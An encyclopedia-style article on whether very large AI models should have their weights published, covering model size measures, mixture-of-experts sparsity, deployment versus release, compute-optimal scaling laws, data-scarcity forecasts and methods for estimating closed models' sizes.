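# Models too large for public deployment and the release of open weights

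## Weights, model size and the difference between deploying and releasing

An artificial intelligence (AI) model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them. The company that trains such a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to them, or it can release an open-weight model by putting them on the internet for anyone to download. Some open-weight models became very large in 2026. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and which few people own the hardware to run. The French company Mistral followed in October with a model of about one trillion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. American developers generally keep the weights of their most capable models private,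 according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Companies and governments now disagree about whether anyone should publish such models, and the models' size has become part of the dispute.

### What a model is made of

Current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is the strength of one connection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines parameters a little more broadly, as all the numbers that a model learns in training, but weights make up nearly all of them and most writers use the two words interchangeably. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. After many repetitions, the parameters hold most of what the model has learned. Anyone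 with the parameters and a machine able to run them can use and modify the model without the developer's help.

The pieces of text are tokens: words or parts of words. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, puts the training data of large language models in the trillions of tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training. A common estimate for it is

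training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens,

so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

There is no official definition of a large model. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) points out that "large" can refer to the number of parameters, the memory needed to hold them, or the computation or money involved. Models can rank differently on these measures. Google's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, performed better than earlier and much larger models because it was trained on more data. Lohn concludes that training compute is a better guide to a model's capability than parameter count. Parameter count is more useful for judging how hard a model is to store.

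A parameter count can refer to total parameters, which are all the numbers the machine must store, or active parameters, which are the ones that process a given token. In an ordinary, or dense, network the two are the same, because every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts network divides the bulkiest parts of its layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router in each of those layers sends each token to a few of them. Sparsity is the total parameters divided by the active parameters, so a model with one trillion total parameters and 8x sparsity uses 125 billion per token. The router makes a new selection for every token, so Lohn's comparison of the design to several specialized models stitched together, with each query going to the most suitable one, can mislead. The design greatly reduces arithmetic but doesn't save memory, because whoever serves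 the model has to keep all the experts quickly accessible, even though most are idle at any moment.

The memory needed for a model's weights is its total parameter count multiplied by the bytes per parameter. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that this takes at least eleven of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each and cost roughly $25,000 apiece at the time. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 8 bits, the same model fills 405 gigabytes and runs on eight chips, sometimes with a loss in quality. The model's working data take up another 123 gigabytes at its maximum text length of 128,000 tokens.

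Distillation is a different way to get a smaller model. The developer trains a "student" on the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. Solaiman and colleagues mention a distilled version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that has 8 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer. It is less certain how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires. Lohn describes Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made without access to ChatGPT's weights, by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's answers. The researchers reported that human evaluators found Alpaca comparable to ChatGPT. Others then showed that it had learned the style of the answers more than their content, and further work narrowed the gap again.

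### Deploying and releasing

Deploying a model means putting it to use, and public deployment means offering it to the general public, through an app or through a paid interface (an API) that other companies' software can call. Neither requires the developer to publish the weights. The word "release" has more than one meaning. Bengio and colleagues count access through an API as one form of "model release", so in their usage a company can release a model while keeping its weights on its own servers. For questions about weights, it is more useful to define releasing a model as publishing its weights, because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights the way it can switch off an API.

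*Internal deployment* is the usual term for using a system that performs tasks and generates value "only within the organization that created it", as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) puts it. The internal version may differ from any that customers see. Companies often use versions that comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers, which an outside chatbot cannot. Internal use often comes before public release, though a model can also stay internal permanently. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before their release.

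*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects limiting "internal deployment" to models that only the developer uses. It argues that how much autonomy a company gives a model internally, and under what controls, matters just as much if customers can use the same model, and it prefers "unreleased models" for those that outsiders cannot reach. This is a good objection when discussing oversight inside companies, but the narrower sense is still the relevant one for model size, since a model too expensive to offer would have no users outside the company.

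*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, defines an open-weight model as one "whose parameters are publicly available for download". It stresses that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them, and that after release the company can neither see what people do with the weights nor stop anyone from training the safeguards away.

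Releasing a model's weights also does not make it open source. A fully open-source model comes with its training data, training code and documentation, under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share it. Experts disagree about which of these components are essential and whether a thorough description of the data is enough. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that downloadable weights without the rest amount to "open distribution", because people can run the model but cannot find out what it learned from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, requires. But it also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers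 and published its weights, data and training code.

Offering a model to the public and publishing its weights are separate decisions, and developers have made them in every combination.

| | Developer publishes the weights | Developer keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer offers the model to the public** | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, 2026) |
| **Developer does not offer the model to the public** | GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) |

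Moonshot was already selling subscriptions to Kimi K3 when it released the model's full weights. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) dates the release to 27 July. GPT-5.6 Sol is the more familiar commercial case, a service whose weights stay private. OpenAI first withheld the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, for fear of misuse, and later published it, although the company had no public service at the time. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

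The table records what developers decided, not what other people can do with the models. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access because a developer may publish everything and most people may still lack the hardware, skill or documentation to use it. Kimi K3 and GPT-2 are in the same column, but of the two, only GPT-2 can run on an ordinary laptop. Lohn found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama had 25 times as many downloads in 2023 as the 65-billion-parameter version, and suggests this is partly because the smaller one runs on a single chip. The smaller version is also faster and good enough for many narrow tasks, so the figure does not measure how many people wanted the larger one but could not run it. People can also run a model without owning the hardware, by renting servers by the hour or paying a hosting company that has already loaded the weights.

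### The argument from size

In these terms, the argument that size should alter the treatment of open weights has three steps:

1. Training on more data calls for larger models.
2. Beyond some size the public cannot run a model, and its own developer may not offer it.
3. The rules for publishing weights should therefore change.

The first step describes what developers do when they want the best model for a given amount of training compute. They can instead keep a model the same size and train it on more data, and they have a reason to, because a smaller model costs less to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models trained on 20 times more data per parameter than the Chinchilla research recommended.

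The second step contains two claims, one about the public and one about developers, and evidence for the first is only weak support for the second. Running costs rise with scale, but more slowly than training costs. Under Chinchilla scaling, parameters and training tokens grow in proportion. Training compute is proportional to their product, so each grows as the square root of compute, and the cost of producing a token scales with the number of parameters. Lohn concludes that a developer who spends 100 times more on training gets a model that costs about 10 times more to run. That increase is a reason to charge more for the model, but not obviously a reason to withhold it.

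Memory can be a harder limit. Large models run efficiently only on a scale-up system, a group of chips connected so closely that they act almost as one machine. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of posts on AI hardware, puts the memory capacity of Nvidia's older eight-chip servers at 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes and that of its newer racks at 14 to 20. While the racks were scarce, a company that depended on Nvidia chips had to keep its models smaller, accept higher costs or serve fewer users. But Nesov was describing a shortage during a change of equipment, which more racks would relieve.

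Writers disagree about the third step. Some think that size makes publication less harmful. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* roughly estimates that a model on the scale of Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need on the order of 100 H100 chips, at a cost of about $10,000 a day, so many more people could download it than run it. The essay concedes that many actors could still find the money. Tse and colleagues reach a similar but more guarded view, that the risk of misuse from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

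Others suggest that publishing weights matters less when a model is expensive to run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers models that need a great deal of computation for each answer. Such models do not necessarily have many parameters, but the economics are similar. If running the model is the main expense, free weights save the user little, and open-weight models become less useful and less worrying. Ord makes an exception for someone who wants only a few very good answers, for instance on how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. That person can spend heavily on each answer, and with enough computation more models could provide it.

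A third group holds that size makes publication more important. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company draw on computers that others have already bought. There is also a political argument. Landay warns that when the strongest models are closed, a few firms decide who gets access and at what price, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls open weights the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. That ownership is limited for a model of this size, since most users would still depend on somebody else's data center, though they could at least change hosts.

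Part of the disagreement comes from having different people in mind as the ones running the model. Interconnects compares people who can download a model with people who can pay for a hundred chips, while Chan is thinking of companies that already own the chips. Both can be right about the same model. A hosting company can sell access to people who could never run the weights themselves, and some of those customers may be the attackers whom the cost of hardware was supposed to keep out. But the host, unlike the original developer, can monitor what they do and cut them off.

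## Why more training data leads to larger models

When developers buy more training compute, they get the best results by increasing both the amount of data and the number of parameters, so datasets and models grow together. More text alone doesn't call for a larger model. If the amount of compute is fixed, training on more tokens requires a smaller model. Researchers have to measure how best to divide compute between data and parameters, and their answers have changed since 2022.

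### The best size for a compute budget

The earlier estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the operations each parameter needs per token, which are about two to run the token through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared this estimate with a detailed operation count for mixture-of-experts models and found that the two nearly agree.

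To choose between N and D, researchers train many small models and record each one's loss, which is its error in predicting text it has not seen. They then fit a formula to the results, usually

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of having too few parameters and the third is the cost of having too little data. The fit supplies A, B, α and β. Since D = C/(6N), a fixed budget leaves only N to choose, and the loss is lowest where

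αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At that point, moving a little compute from parameters to data would gain as much as it lost. It follows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). In practice α and β come out nearly equal, which gives the square-root growth mentioned earlier and a ratio that barely changes. If r is the best number of tokens per parameter, then

N = √(C/6r) and D = rN.

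The ratio of training tokens to parameters, r, depends on the fitted constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with both exponents at 0.35, r is 20 only if the data coefficient B is about 2.85 times the model-size coefficient A. A different dataset or training method can give a different ratio.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from Google DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper. Its researchers trained more than 400 models, and one of their three methods of analysis gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. They then trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 for each of its 70 billion parameters. The paper estimated that a model with 280 billion parameters, the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, made sense only with about 10²⁵ FLOP of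 training compute and 6.8 trillion tokens.

### From 20 tokens per parameter to 240

Meta repeated the exercise for Llama 3 with its own data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained small models on budgets of up to 10²² FLOP and extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it planned to use. The predicted optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta also found that the loss curve flattens around its lowest point as budgets grow, so a somewhat smaller or larger model would have done almost as well. Developers who train a smaller model on extra data, as many do, therefore give up less performance at larger budgets.

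Vladimir Nesov, whose posts on AI hardware came up earlier, starts from Meta's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter and adjusts it for sparsity. He bases the adjustment on work by Abnar and colleagues, who trained mixture-of-experts models on compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP, with up to 98% of the experts idle for any given token. At every budget, the sparser models had a lower loss. The best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense one but fewer active parameters, so each token took less compute and the same budget covered more tokens. Nesov reads their charts as showing that a model with 8x sparsity needs about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one, and a model with 30x sparsity about 6 times as many, which gives ratios of about 120 and 240.

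The formulas above show what each ratio would mean for a budget of 10²⁷ FLOP:

| Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla, dense) | 2.9 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 40 (Llama 3, dense) | 2.0 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 82 trillion |
| 120 (Nesov, 8x sparsity) | 1.2 trillion | 9.4 trillion | 141 trillion |
| 240 (Nesov, 30x sparsity) | 0.8 trillion | 25 trillion | 200 trillion |

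The sparser models use up the supply of text faster. But the last two rows combine a ratio that Meta extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with multipliers that Abnar and colleagues measured at less than a ten-thousandth of that compute. Nobody has published a direct measurement of the ratio of 240 at the scale where Nesov applies it.

### When unique data runs out

Nesov assumes that a developer can collect at most 200 trillion tokens of unique training data, perhaps half of them text and the rest from images, audio and video. He expects a leading developer to use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict its data. At 30x sparsity and 240 tokens per active parameter, the ideal model would have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on 900 trillion tokens, about 4.5 times the assumed maximum.

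The developer can make up for the missing data by repeating the data it has, building a larger model, or both. Nesov splits the 4.5x shortfall equally between the two, so each covers a factor of about 2.1, the square root of 4.5. The developer makes 2.1 passes over the data, or epochs, and multiplies the active parameters by 2.1. The model then has 7.9 trillion active parameters and, at 30x sparsity, about 240 trillion in total. It uses the same compute as the ideal model.

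If U is the number of unique tokens, the rule amounts to

N = (C/6)^¾ / (r^¼ × U^½).

Once data is short, the best model size grows with the three-quarters power of compute instead of the square root, so a hundredfold increase in compute makes the best model about 32 times larger instead of 10 times. Finding more unique data would make the best model smaller.

Nesov's estimates for three years are these:

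| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Power for the chips | 0.3 gigawatts | 3 gigawatts | 11 gigawatts |
| Sparsity | 8x | 30x | 30x |
| Ideal tokens per active parameter | 120 | 240 | 240 |
| Ideal number of tokens | 160 trillion | 900 trillion | 3,000 trillion |
| Shortfall against 200 trillion | none | 4.5-fold | 15-fold |
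| Passes over the data | 1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Active parameters | 1.3 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 240 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion |

This is one analyst's forecast. All three columns assume three months of pretraining in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chips' top speed. The power figures are guesses about how much of its computing capacity a leading company would set aside for one model, and the jump to 30x sparsity assumes the racks of 2028 will have room for such models. Nesov adds that a new training method could make the calculation irrelevant at any time.

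The total parameter count grows roughly 22-fold between 2026 and 2028, before rounding. More compute contributes a factor of 3.9, the change in sparsity about 2.7, and the data shortage the remaining 2.1. The change in sparsity adds many more idle parameters for each active one, which is partly offset by a drop in the number of active parameters. Most of the increase therefore does not depend on the data shortage, and sparsity, which is a design choice, accounts for more than half of what is left after compute.

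### Whether the ratio stays fixed

Some of Nesov's commenters objected to the constant ratio, and one recommended Farseer, a newer scaling law that Li, Zheng and colleagues introduced in *Predictable Scale* (2025). They trained about 1,000 models and concluded that the Chinchilla formula has the wrong form because it treats extra data as equally useful to models of every size. Farseer lets the benefit vary with model size. It predicted the error of a 25-billion-parameter model, far larger than those used in the fit, to within 0.5%. Across all the test models outside the fitted range, its predictions were off by an average of 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for the Chinchilla formula. Under Farseer, the best number of tokens per parameter keeps rising with compute, and a ratio of 20 is right only at around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP.

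Nesov replied that the Farseer experiments stop at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and that a roughly stable ratio seems more likely a priori. The commenter then went back to the published data and found that a Chinchilla-type formula explained more than 99% of the variation but was systematically off at both ends of the range. The commenter was not sure that Farseer, which has nine fitted constants compared with Chinchilla's five, was the right replacement.

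The commenter has a point that the ratio of tokens to parameters should rise with compute. In Meta's fit, tokens grow as the 0.53 power of compute, which leaves 0.47 for parameters. If that trend continued from Llama 3 to the 2028 budget, the ratio would rise by about 45%. But the ratio affects the forecast less than the argument suggests, because the formula for scarce data uses only its fourth root. If the right ratio for 2028 were 960 instead of 240, the model would still have 5.6 trillion active and about 170 trillion total parameters, and training would take three passes over the data instead of two.

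Data quality also affects the ratio. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original result, cites evidence that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. Nesov expects average quality to fall as datasets grow, which would raise the ratio.

### Repeating data or enlarging the model

The equal split is less well supported. Nesov treated the data shortage differently in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), which estimated that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Nesov doubted that repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times would be a good substitute, and expected developers to use the compute for other things.

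The idea of enlarging the model instead comes from Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters for as many as 16 passes and added a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version the penalty is

P × (number of passes − 1) × N/U,

where P is a fitted constant. Repeated text still teaches the model something, but the model also starts to memorize it, and larger models memorize sooner. In the fullest version each further pass does more damage than the one before. Past a certain amount of compute, a developer does better with a larger model and fewer passes.

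They tested this by training models with the settings each formula gave. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated tokens as new, gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes over the data. Their formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, and it lowered perplexity, a measure of error, from 20.4 to 17.7.

That test fits Nesov's rule almost exactly, since a tenfold data shortage led to a model about three times larger, trained for three passes. Their other two tests fit it less well. For shortages of 12-fold and 8-fold, the formula gave five passes and models only 2.5 and 1.8 times larger. The balance also depends on the training settings. When Lovelace and colleagues used much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero and discourages memorization, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained for four passes beat a 5-billion-parameter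 model trained for two passes with the usual weight decay. Nesov concedes that experiments at around 10¹⁹ FLOP are not very convincing evidence about models trained with at least a billion times more compute.

A later paper, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), suggests that repeating data makes up for nearly all of a data shortfall, so the best model is hardly any larger than it would be with unlimited data. Chai and Xiong trained dense models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over the data and found that a token seen for the second time is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. When they held the unique data fixed and increased compute, the best number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, stayed between 16 and 24, against about 25 with fresh data. Applied to the 2028 case, this would give 3.7 to 4.7 trillion active parameters trained for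 roughly four passes, and 110 to 140 trillion total parameters, about half of Nesov's figure.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Chai and Xiong estimate that training on 500 million unique tokens reaches its lowest loss with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and they predict that any further compute makes the model worse. Lovelace and colleagues used roughly four to eight times more compute than that in their tests with the same number of unique tokens. They were studying what to do after repetition stops helping. A 4.5-fold shortage of data seems too small to reach that point, which favors Chai and Xiong for 2028. A 15-fold shortage is probably past it, since Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones at about 10 passes when there are 240 tokens per parameter.

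There may also be a limit on model size in 2031. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a formula in which the best model size for a fixed amount of unique data levels off, even with unlimited compute, because the harm from overfitting eventually outweighs the benefit of adding parameters. Nesov's rule has no such limit. If the limit exists, a developer with 200 trillion tokens might have no use for 1.4 quadrillion parameters.

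Researchers don't yet know whether very large datasets can be usefully repeated more or fewer times than small ones. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* proves that they can be repeated more times for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. A commenter on Nesov's 2025 essay guessed the opposite for language models, reasoning that a dataset of tens of trillions of tokens already contains the same ideas many times in different words.

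### The choice of 30x sparsity

Repeating training data is a particular problem for the sparse models in the forecast. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters and training tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were repeats. Repetition began to hurt the dense models at around 8 passes and the sparse ones at 4. The sparse models still outperformed the dense ones up to 16 passes, but were worse by 32. The damage increased with total parameters, not active ones. They attribute this to the router settling early in training on which tokens go to which expert, so each expert keeps seeing the same small part of the data and memorizes it.

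Nesov's 2.1 passes for 2028 are below the point where this damage appeared, and the 3.9 passes for 2031 are right at it. But the forecast models would have far less data for their size. One of the small models had 244 million total parameters and was trained for four passes on 400 million unique tokens, which is 1.6 tokens per parameter. The 2028 model would have 0.8 and the 2031 model 0.14. If total parameters determine how fast a model memorizes, the problem is worse than the number of passes alone indicates. Jha and colleagues found a partial remedy in strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With it, sparse models outperformed dense ones even at 64 passes, though they still did worse than models trained on fresh data.

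*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result with a different kind of sparsity. Individual weights are set to zero, and training keeps changing which ones. This spread the learning over more parameters and kept repeated data useful for longer. Even so, when data was fixed and the only goal was the lowest loss, the best models had about half their weights at zero, or 2x sparsity. Higher sparsity was better when saving compute was also a goal. These sparsity levels don't carry over directly to Nesov's models, because a mixture-of-experts model groups its weights into fixed experts.

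Even with unlimited training data, the case for extreme sparsity depends on ignoring the time that chips lose to moving data between experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) confirmed that if only arithmetic is counted, the sparsest model in the range studied always has the lowest predicted loss. When the time lost to moving data was included, a moderately sparse model did better than the sparsest one for a small cluster running for five days, because it used the chips more efficiently. Abnar and colleagues, whose results Nesov relies on, had left that time out. They found that sparse models did worse at reading comprehension than dense models with the same loss, so a lower loss may overstate what sparsity gains.

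Nesov agrees that scarce data makes high sparsity less helpful. The choice of sparsity changes the forecast more than the dispute over Farseer does. With 8x sparsity and a ratio of 120, the same rule gives the 2028 model 9.4 trillion active parameters but only 75 trillion in total.

### How much data there is

The figure of 200 trillion unique tokens is a guess. In the 2025 essay, Nesov noted that the recent models Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout were trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens. He also noted that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion before filtering. Filtering can remove nearly all of that. Jha and colleagues mention a widely used dataset that keeps 2.4% of a 280-trillion-token crawl, which leaves less than 7 trillion. But one commenter pointed out that nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have collected, including images, video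 and their users' code.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would have the equivalent of between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. That range allows for several passes over the data, so it should be compared with the total tokens Nesov's models would process, including repeats. Those totals are 420 trillion in 2028 and 780 trillion in 2031, both near the bottom of the range. Under the equal-split rule, halving the unique data to 100 trillion tokens would raise the 2028 model to about 330 trillion total parameters, while doubling it to 400 trillion tokens would lower the model to 170 trillion parameters. With 900 trillion or more unique tokens, there would be no data shortfall and the model would have 110 trillion parameters.

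Epoch AI thought that text written by AI models might add substantially to the supply of training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes the number of tokens from the information in them, and warns that generated text can amplify a model's biases if developers produce or filter it badly. To the extent that synthetic text replaces fresh text, it reduces the shortfall and weakens the reason to build a larger model.

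The ratios in this section apply to training a model to predict existing text. They don't determine how large a model should be for reinforcement learning, in which it practices on tasks and is rewarded for success. In 2025, in the early days of reasoning models, Nesov saw no public evidence that reinforcement learning scaled beyond modest amounts. If it takes a growing share of the compute, less is left for pretraining. Moving half of the 2028 compute budget to reinforcement learning would reduce the forecast from 240 to about 140 trillion total parameters. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate enormous amounts of text, and each token takes less compute to produce when fewer parameters are active.

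## How large frontier models are now

Nesov's forecast assumes that leading developers build models close to the size that makes the best use of their training compute, but in 2023 and 2024 they appear to have built much smaller ones. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, traced the growth of OpenAI's models from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, released in March 2023. If that trend had continued, the best models at the end of 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion. Erdil inferred from prices and speeds that OpenAI's GPT-4o had only about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The best open-weight models of the time, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, had 123 billion and 70 billion, and both outperformed the original GPT-4 on benchmarks.

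### Why models shrank

Part of the explanation is the demand that followed ChatGPT. A developer trains a model once but pays to run it for every token that customers send or receive. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so the total over its lifetime is roughly

6ND + 2NT,

where T is the number of tokens the model processes for its users. The training optimum described earlier considers only the first term. When T is large, a smaller N saves money even if D has to rise to make up for it.

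If both exponents in the loss formula are 0.35, a developer who halves a dense model from its optimal size needs about 2.5 times as much data to reach the same loss. Training then costs 25% more, but each token costs half as much to serve. The smaller model becomes cheaper overall once it has processed 1.5 times as many tokens in use as the larger one would have trained on. If the larger model would have trained on 16 trillion tokens, the break-even point is 24 trillion tokens of use.

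Overtraining, as developers use the term, means training a model on more data than the training optimum. Meta did more of this with Llama 3 than with Llama 2. Epoch AI's table *training tokens per parameter* lists Llama 2 70B at 29 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 70B at 214. Training compute rose almost tenfold between the two, while the model stayed the same size.

Erdil also lists causes that have less to do with the number of users. Developers distilled large models into small ones. The Chinchilla paper replaced an older scaling law that had recommended too many parameters for the data, a one-time correction. Reasoning models may write ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, which makes cheap, fast tokens more valuable. Developers also began to spend compute on generating training text, so they could use a larger budget without enlarging the model.

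The 3.1-fold yearly growth in tokens per active parameter that Epoch AI published in August 2025 fits this account, but overtraining explains only part of it. The later models in the data are also sparser, and sparser models have a higher optimal ratio. Moonshot's Kimi K2 trained on 484 tokens per active parameter, 24 times the Chinchilla ratio. But Nesov puts the optimal ratio at about 240 for a model with Kimi K2's 31x sparsity, so by that standard Moonshot used only twice the optimal amount of data. Per total parameter, Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 tokens, fewer than Chinchilla did.

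### The return of growth

Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. He thought existing hardware could serve a model of 100 trillion parameters at about $3,000 per million output tokens, but that few customers would pay that much when a smaller model could reason for longer.

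Among open-weight models, for which anyone can check the size, growth has clearly returned:

| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 670 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | by April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion |

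The largest total parameter count in the table rose about fourfold in 19 months. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) called Kimi K3 the largest open-weight release up to that point, and no developer appears to have published a larger one since. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported a successor in November, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters. In December the Chinese company MiniMax introduced M4, with 2.74 trillion total and 66 billion active parameters. This may be the model that Constantin's *MiniMax plans China's biggest AI model, and will open-source it* (2026) described as six times the size of the company's previous flagship.

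Most of this growth is in total parameters, which a machine has to store, rather than in the parameters used for each token. Mistral Large 4 has eight times as many total parameters as Mistral Large 2 but uses fewer than half as many per token. Kimi K3 is seven times larger than Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B but uses about a quarter as many parameters per token. Because these models are so sparse, the pressure Erdil described now limits total parameter counts less than it did.

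Kimi K3 has only about 28% of the total parameters and 8% of the active parameters that Nesov estimated for 2026. That estimate assumed a leading company with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, and the publishers of open weights have much less. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral trained the model on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months. Even at 40% of the chips' top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as Nesov assumes, that is roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of the forecast compute. Sparsity has increased faster than Nesov forecast. The forecast assumed 8x for 2026 and 30x for 2028, but Kimi K3 is already at 27x and MiniMax M4 at 42x.

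### Estimating closed models from price and speed

Testing the forecast properly would require the sizes of the leading closed models, which their developers don't publish. Outsiders have two main ways to estimate them. The older one, which Erdil used, infers size from speed and price. A chip has to read a model's active weights from memory to produce each token, so a smaller model answers faster and uses less hardware. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

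To estimate model sizes from these figures, Erdil modeled how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip-hour, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o's speed and price matched a version about one eighth as large as GPT-4, though he warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million tokens. A very efficient operator might have matched that even with GPT-4 by giving up all profit, so the estimate of 400 billion parameters for Sonnet is weaker and depends on Anthropic charging a substantial markup.

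The method requires guesses about profit margins, chips, quantization and how many requests the company handles at once. It is also better for estimating active parameters than total parameters. Erdil's scaled-down versions kept GPT-4's proportions, but if OpenAI made GPT-4o sparser, the model could have considerably more than 200 billion total parameters and be just as fast and cheap.

### Estimating them from obscure facts

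Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to avoid these guesses by measuring how many facts a model can recall. A model can't work out the year a provincial university opened the way it can work out an arithmetic problem, so it must have stored that fact to recall it. Earlier research suggests that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the number of unrelated facts it can recall sets a minimum on its size.

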